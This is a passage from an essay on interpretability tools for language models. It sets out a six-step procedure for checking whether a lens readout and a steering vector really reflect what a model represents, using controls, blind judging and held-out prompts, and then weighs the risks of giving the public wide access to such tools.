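Users can catch most of the mistakes above with a few dozen short replies and a text file. Suppose a user asks a local model to "Describe a rainy morning in one sentence" and sees "gloomy" in the J-lens readout. The user suspects that the model associates rain with gloom, and that this association makes its descriptions gloomier.

**1. The user writes down a prediction before testing.** They might write, "For most prompts about rain, but few others, 'gloomy' will be in the top ten in at least three neighbouring middle layers. Subtracting its direction will at least halve the number of gloomy replies." The user also chooses the number of prompts and replies beforehand, to avoid stopping as soon as the results look good.

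**2. The user tries neutral prompts**, running 20 prompts about rain and 20 neutral ones about bookshelves, recipes and trains. If "gloomy" meets the criterion for 14 rain prompts and 12 neutral ones, the model or the lens tends to produce that word whatever the topic. If it meets the criterion for 14 rain prompts and 2 neutral ones, the suspicion is worth pursuing.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) shows how misleading a readout can be without this step. The researchers fed images into a language model and checked whether a lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the parts of each image that showed the animal. Until about layer 45, the logit lens also ranked "dog" above "cat" on pictures of cats, because it was biased towards "dog" whatever the picture. They therefore subtracted the rate on cat pictures from the rate on dog pictures. If the user does the same here, the difference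 is 10 percentage points in the first case and 60 in the second.

**3. A second reading method can check the lens.** A probe made from gloomy and cheerful texts is a good choice, as long as few of the texts mention the weather. Otherwise the probe may detect rain and seem to confirm the lens. The probe's score should be higher for the rain prompts than for the neutral ones. A second score calculated from the same J-lens direction would add nothing, because it would repeat any mistake in the first.

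To test the "gloomy" direction, the user subtracts it from the activations at one layer and generates 20 replies, each with a different seed. The user then reuses those seeds for three controls: no steering, a random vector, and the direction for an unrelated word such as "wooden". Both control vectors are scaled to the same length as the "gloomy" one. A program can make the random vector for a model of Qwen3.8-27B's width by drawing 5,120 numbers from a bell curve and rescaling the result.

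Each reply needs a fresh chat with prompt caching switched off, for the reasons given earlier. With thinking mode off, 80 replies of about 30 tokens each take about two minutes at 20 tokens a second. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Setting | Gloomy | Not gloomy | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| "Gloomy" subtracted | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Random vector | 11 | 9 | 0 |
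| "Wooden" subtracted | 12 | 8 | 0 |

If the "gloomy" direction and the random vector had the same effect, a gap at least as large as 4 against 11 in the predicted direction would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. If all three vectors had reduced the count to about 4, the likely explanation would be that any disturbance of this size changes the replies. Without the last column, a vector that just breaks the model could look successful, because garbled replies aren't gloomy either.

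The direction for an unrelated token is a stricter control than a random direction, which may not correspond to anything the model uses. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, used both. Intervening along the chosen lens direction produced 11 corrections, while a random direction, the direction for an unrelated token and the direction for the true token produced none. The true token's direction was an especially good control because it disturbed the output as much as the intervention did.

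This example subtracts a fixed vector instead of ablating the direction because ablation would make the random control too weak. A random direction barely overlaps with any given activation, so ablating it hardly changes anything. Ablating almost any meaningful direction would seem to have a large effect by comparison.

**5. The user judges the replies blind.** They shuffle all 80 replies and hide which setting produced each one before marking any as gloomy or not. Someone who doesn't know the prediction would be an even better judge. Bo and colleagues' participants felt more in control of their favourite chatbot whether or not they were, and someone who has spent an evening making a vector may be no more objective about its effects.

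**6. Repeating the test on new prompts.** A user who tries five layers at four strengths each has 20 chances to get a lucky result. If each has a 2.4 per cent chance of looking this good by accident, there is about a 38 per cent chance that at least one will. It is therefore best to choose the layer and strength using one set of prompts and run the real test on another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, recommends testing whether a steering vector's effect is stable across strengths, seeds and rewordings of the prompt. It also recommends looking for side effects and for anything else the texts used to make the vector have in common.

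Someone who just wants livelier bedtime stories only needs to check that the vector is active and compare a few replies with and without it. The full six-step procedure is for claims about what the model represents or why it behaves as it does, especially claims that will be posted online.

### Wide access and its risks

The strongest argument for giving these tools to everyone is that people use them sensibly. The philosophy students soon noticed that a lens offers "only a partial view", as one put it, and several asked for a way to test whether the model uses what the lens shows, which researchers also want to know. DimSteer's users found changes they wanted but hadn't known how to request. One had struggled to describe a storm that felt more uncomfortable, and recognised the idea in a slider called "Dissonance". More users would also try more unusual models and settings, where silent software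 faults are likely to turn up.

A display of a model's internals can look more authoritative than it is. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found that adding detailed but distracting information to an explanation persuaded people that a biased model was fair and useful. The experiment used a predictive model, not a chatbot, but a grid of 64 layers or a dashboard with 26 moving graphs also contains detail that most viewers can't evaluate. People who never used the tool can be misled too, for example by a screenshot of a model's supposed feelings.

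These risks are a better argument for changing the interfaces than for limiting who can use them. When DimSteer offered a view highlighting the differences between drafts, 13 of the 16 participants used it, and 9 kept it open throughout their slider tasks. People evidently check their results when the check is already on the screen. saklas has some of the necessary parts, including an unsteered column, fixed seeds and a tool that compares several strengths. A button that replaces the current vector with a random one of the same length would take little code and let users see whether the direction matters.
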